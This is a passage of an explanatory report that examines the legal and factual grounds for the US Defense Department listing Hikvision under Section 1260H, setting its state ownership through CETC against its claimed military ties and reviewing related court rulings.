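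Charters record what a committee may do, but none of this research shows what Hikvision's committee actually does. That would require comparing the committee's discussions with the board's later decisions. Hikvision publishes board resolutions, but its Party committee's minutes and any instructions from CETHIK's committee are not public. Lin and Milhaupt urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose which directors also sit on an internal Party committee, arguing that investors would learn how much influence the party-state has. Such a rule would not cover Hikvision, whose shares trade in Shenzhen.

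## Is Hikvision a military company

The US Defense Department lists Hikvision as a "Chinese military company" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The legal definition includes companies that SASAC owns, even if they make nothing for the armed forces, as long as they do business in the United States. Hikvision probably meets that definition because of its owner, regardless of what it has sold to the military. There is no public evidence that it works mainly for the armed forces, which is what the term would mean in ordinary speech.

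### Military-civil fusion and CETC

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and resources between the civilian economy and the armed forces. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Defense Department believes the policy lets the People's Liberation Army (PLA) acquire technology from companies, universities and research programmes that "appear to be civilian entities".

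Vermilion China's newsletter article *How Private Corporations Support the Chinese Communist Party* describes how military-civil fusion works. A central Party commission helps identify technologies in which China has a bottleneck. State bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), then support companies that develop these technologies commercially, and the armed forces later adapt the results. A company can therefore contribute to military-civil fusion by making a good civilian product, which makes it hard to say which companies count as military.

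CETC is a much clearer case, since it supplies the armed forces with radar and other electronics. The Defense Department also ties it to SASTIND, the agency that oversees science and technology in China's defence industry. But CETC has many civilian businesses, so its military work doesn't show what any one subsidiary does. Hikvision does help CETC financially, because about 42% of every dividend goes to the CETC bloc.

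### Hikvision's dealings with the armed forces and police

The most specific evidence about Hikvision itself comes from IPVM, which searched public documents and online material. According to LatestLY's *Hikvision, World's Largest Surveillance Gear Maker, Has Ties to Chinese Military*, a May 2021 news report on the findings, Hikvision sold drones and related equipment to the Chinese air force in 2019, and also supplied it with cameras and conducted a study with weapons experts.

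The sales to the air force don't prove that Hikvision designed anything for combat, because armed forces buy cameras for other uses, such as guarding their bases. To judge how close the relationship was, we would need to know how much the air force bought, what it used the equipment for and whether it kept buying after 2019.

The study is harder to reconcile with Hikvision's denials. In June 2020 a spokesperson said that Hikvision "has never participated in any R&D work for military applications", according to *Hikvision Among Companies Declared by DOD to Be Backed by Chinese Military*, an article in the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration. The study casts doubt on so broad a denial, but both could be true, since weapons experts can study things other than weapons. The sales don't contradict the denial, which covers only research and development.

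IPVM had found a closer government tie in 2016, but to the police. For an Nvidia conference, Hikvision described its executive Pu Shiliang as also having roles at CETC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's national police. IPVM argued that the ministry post gave Hikvision an advantage in selling to the government, China's largest buyer of video surveillance. That may be right, but the ministry is not part of the armed forces.

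Pu's post could still matter under US law because Section 1260H now covers companies affiliated with Chinese "police" and "law enforcement" as well as with the PLA. The Defense Department used a similar ground, affiliation with Chinese security forces, to list the surveillance company NetPosa, but did not use that ground for Hikvision.

### How the US test changed

The Department first listed Hikvision in June 2020, under a defence law for fiscal year 1999. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral described that law as covering companies that the PLA "owned or controlled". CETC's stake would not have met this original test, because CETC belongs to SASAC, not the PLA.

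However, Congress had widened the test in 2004 to include companies linked to Chinese government ministries and companies that China's defence industry owned or controlled. This made CETC's control of Hikvision relevant in 2020, even though the PLA itself had no stake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the 2004 change in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling on another listed company.

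| Period | Law | Whose ownership could qualify a company | Would CETC's stake in Hikvision count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1998 | 1999 defence law | The PLA | No |
| From 2004 | The same law, widened | The PLA or China's defence industry | Probably |
| From January 2021 | Section 1260H | The PLA or other bodies under the Central Military Commission | Not by itself |
| From 23 December 2024 | Section 1260H, amended | Also SASAC, MIIT, SASTIND and others | Yes, if 42% amounts to ownership |

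SASAC ownership became a sufficient ground when the amendment took effect on 23 December 2024. Until then, the Department needed another ground under Section 1260H, such as the company being a "military-civil fusion contributor". A company can be listed only if it also does commercial business and operates in the United States, directly or indirectly.

In November 2020, President Trump issued an executive order that began a separate ban on investment. President Biden replaced it in June 2021 with a version aimed at two industries, "defense and related materiel" and "surveillance technology" (Hawes and Li, 2023, *Legal Sanctions on "Communist Chinese Military Companies"*). Hikvision is on the resulting Treasury list, so Americans generally may not buy its shares. But a company can be listed for surveillance technology alone, so being on the list doesn't show that it has a military tie.

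### The reasons published in June 2026

The 2024 amendment also requires the Department to publish a reason for each listing. It released a list with reasons in February 2026, withdrew it about an hour later and published the final version on 10 June. In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, the Department makes three claims about Hikvision:

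- SASAC indirectly owns it.
- It is "directly affiliated with the PLA".
- It is a military-civil fusion contributor because it receives government funding through its designation as a "Single Champion".

Hikvision's own filings support the first claim. The Department has published no evidence for the second. Its notice names no military unit, contract, project or date, and describes CETC as only "indirectly" affiliated with the PLA. The Department may have been thinking of dealings between Hikvision and the armed forces that don't go through CETC, such as the air force sales, but the notice defines neither word.

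| Company | Stated link to SASAC | Stated link to the PLA | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETC | Directly owned and controlled | Indirectly affiliated | Affiliated with MIIT and SASTIND; fusion contributor |
| Hikvision | Indirectly owned | Directly affiliated | Fusion contributor, through the "Single Champion" award |
| Phenix Optical | Directly controlled, indirectly owned | None | None |
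| CETC Digital Technology | Indirectly owned | None | None |
| Dahua | Indirectly owned | None | Affiliated with MIIT |

The Department made no PLA claim about two other CETC companies, CETC Digital Technology and the lens maker Phenix Optical, which is also a CETHIK holding. This suggests that the Department had something particular to Hikvision in mind, but not that its evidence was good.

The Department uses "indirectly owned" loosely in its notice, giving Dahua the same label as Hikvision even though Dahua is under private control. The label evidently doesn't require a controlling stake, so Hikvision's shareholder table is a better guide to the state's position than the notice.

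#### The "Single Champion" award

MIIT gives the "Single Champion" title to manufacturers that lead the market in a narrow line of products. Winning it doesn't require any work for the armed forces. The Department cites the title as a reason for listing TP-Link, which makes internet routers, and EVE Energy, which makes batteries. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is on the list solely because of this title and "Little Giant", a similar MIIT title for smaller firms.

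The award matters because in December 2024 Congress made it one of the ways a company can legally count as a fusion contributor. The reasoning is that MIIT is part of the system that plans China's military industry, so its support for a company serves military goals. That may be true of the programme as a whole, but an award doesn't show that the armed forces use the winner's products.

Hikvision's entry is also worded slightly differently. It states that the company "receives funding", while most of the others follow the language of the law and state that the company "knowingly received assistance". The notice doesn't give the amount of any funding or the year of the award.

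#### The CETC companies that came off the list

The Department removed ten companies in June 2026, including at least three from the CETC group: Anhui Sun Create Electronics, GLARUN Technology and Taiji Computer. It published no reason, although the law requires one for removals too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026), the Department had determined that the ten didn't operate in the United States.

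That explanation fits the law. The three companies would still have met the ownership condition through CETC, so they could come off the list only by failing another condition. CETC control alone therefore isn't enough to keep a company on the list. Hikvision differs because it has a North American business.

### How judges have read the law

In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Department's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under the older law. The judge read "affiliated" as requiring effective control or common ownership, and criticised the Department for factual errors. Section 1260H now uses the looser phrase "in close formal or informal association". A company can meet that definition without sharing an owner with the PLA, but the association must still be close.

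In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the new definition to WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, and blocked its listing while the case continues. The Department had called WuXi indirectly affiliated with the PLA because of one drug study at a PLA hospital. The Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied for permission to run the study, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories. The court ruled that the Department had misdescribed the work and hadn't explained why the relationship was close. It left open whether laboratory work could ever amount to affiliation.

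The same court doubted that the law covers "indirect" affiliation. That doubt wouldn't help Hikvision, because the Department calls the company's affiliation direct. But the demand for an accurate account of the relationship would apply in Hikvision's case too.

Judges have also asked for more than a token shareholding. In 2025 another judge, ruling on the drone maker DJI, held that ownership under Section 1260H requires "some level of control". The WuXi case involved a much smaller holding. The Department had mistakenly claimed that a state-owned company's fund held 5.32% of WuXi, when the fund had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that this came to about 0.001% of the company.

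DJI's appeal is the best guide to how a court would treat Hikvision's "Single Champion" award. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the court had to decide whether a different state title, "National Enterprise Technology Center", showed that DJI was receiving government assistance. DJI was one of 1,636 such centres. The Department relied on a news article that described their tax breaks and subsidies. DJI objected that the article showed only that it was eligible for these benefits, but Circuit Judge Garcia, writing for the court, found it reasonable to infer that DJI was receiving them. On that reasoning, Hikvision's award would probably satisfy a court too, particularly now that the law names it.

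But DJI won on another point. The Department had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons instead. The appeals court sent that question back. It also did not decide whether the law requires separate proof of a contribution or whether meeting one of the listed criteria is enough. If separate proof is required, Hikvision's award may not support the fusion claim by itself.

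The lidar maker Hesai won its appeal four days later on procedural grounds. A trial judge had upheld its listing in 2025 because it was in a "military-civil fusion enterprise zone", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, reversed that decision because the Department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the listing became final. The court did not decide what the criteria mean.

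### The ownership argument

The case for listing Hikvision because of its owner has three steps:

1. **SASAC owns CETC, and the CETC bloc holds 41.97% of Hikvision.** The company's filings establish this.
2. **A stake of that size counts as indirect ownership.** Section 1260H sets no minimum percentage, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. If the test is some degree of control, CETC meets it, because it can elect most of the board.
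3. **Hikvision does commercial business and operates in the United States.** There is little room to dispute this.

The second step is the most open to challenge. The law lists "owned by" and "controlled by" separately, so Hikvision could argue that ownership requires a majority stake and that 42% gives only control. In its notice, the Department claims control for Phenix Optical but not for Hikvision, and courts judge a listing only on the reasons the Department gave at the time. But the Department could answer this objection by adding the word "controlled" to the next list.

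The ownership argument is therefore legally strong, but it shows only that Hikvision has a state owner. SASAC is a civilian body, and the Department listed China Three Gorges, a hydropower company, solely because SASAC owns and controls it. A listing on this ground is no stronger evidence of military work than the state ownership itself.

### The military-tie argument

The argument that Hikvision itself works with the PLA is much closer to what most people understand by "military company". It also has three steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each:

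1. **Hikvision has had dealings with the armed forces.** IPVM's findings are good evidence of this.
2. **Those dealings amount to a close association.** Some sales and a study with weapons experts don't show this without more detail on their size and purpose.
3. **The association is current.** The law tells the Department to use the most recent information available, but the reported drone sale was in 2019.

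The Department may have better evidence that it hasn't published. It gave a one-sentence reason for listing WuXi but also had a 23-page internal report, which the company first saw after it sued. That report turned out to be based on a misreading of its sources. An unpublished file on Hikvision might be much stronger, but the possibility that one exists isn't a reason to accept the PLA claim.

Hikvision called the 2020 listing "baseless", arguing in part that it was publicly traded and independently run. These points do not refute the ownership argument, and they were not a full answer even in 2020, because the law already covered companies that the defence industry controlled. Hikvision has a stronger case when it disputes the military tie, because the Department has still given no public evidence of one.

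### What the listing does

Since 30 June 2026 the Defense Department has been banned from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it will also be banned from buying their products through other contractors, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. Listed companies also lose access to some contracts and funding from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. This changes little for Hikvision, because the 2018 ban already covers federal purchases of its equipment.

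The Section 1260H listing doesn't stop private American customers from buying Hikvision cameras, and it doesn't ban investment. Investment bans apply to companies on a separate Treasury list. The *Divesting from Communist China's Military Act of 2025*, a U.S. House bill from December 2025, would require the Treasury to add every Section 1260H company to that list. The Commerce Department also has a separate export blacklist, to which it added Hikvision in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang.

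Being listed can damage a company's reputation more than the direct legal effects damage its business. Within weeks of WuXi's listing, customers had cancelled or paused work and a supplier had suspended shipments. Hikvision has had longer to adapt because it first appeared on a Defense Department list in 2020.

A listed company can ask the Department to reconsider by explaining in detail, with evidence, why it should come off the list. This process first appeared with the January 2025 list, according to *New Year, Updated List*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The company can also sue, but a court may uphold a listing if any one of the Department's independent grounds is sound. Hikvision would therefore have to defeat the ownership and fusion claims as well as disprove the PLA tie.

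Hikvision could also challenge its listing under the Hesai ruling if the Department didn't show it the unclassified evidence before listing it in June. But a win on procedure might not last, because the Department could list Hikvision again on the basis of CETC's published shareholding. In WuXi's case, the court left the Department free to relist the company with an accurate and properly explained reason, even though the Department's evidence had failed on all three grounds.
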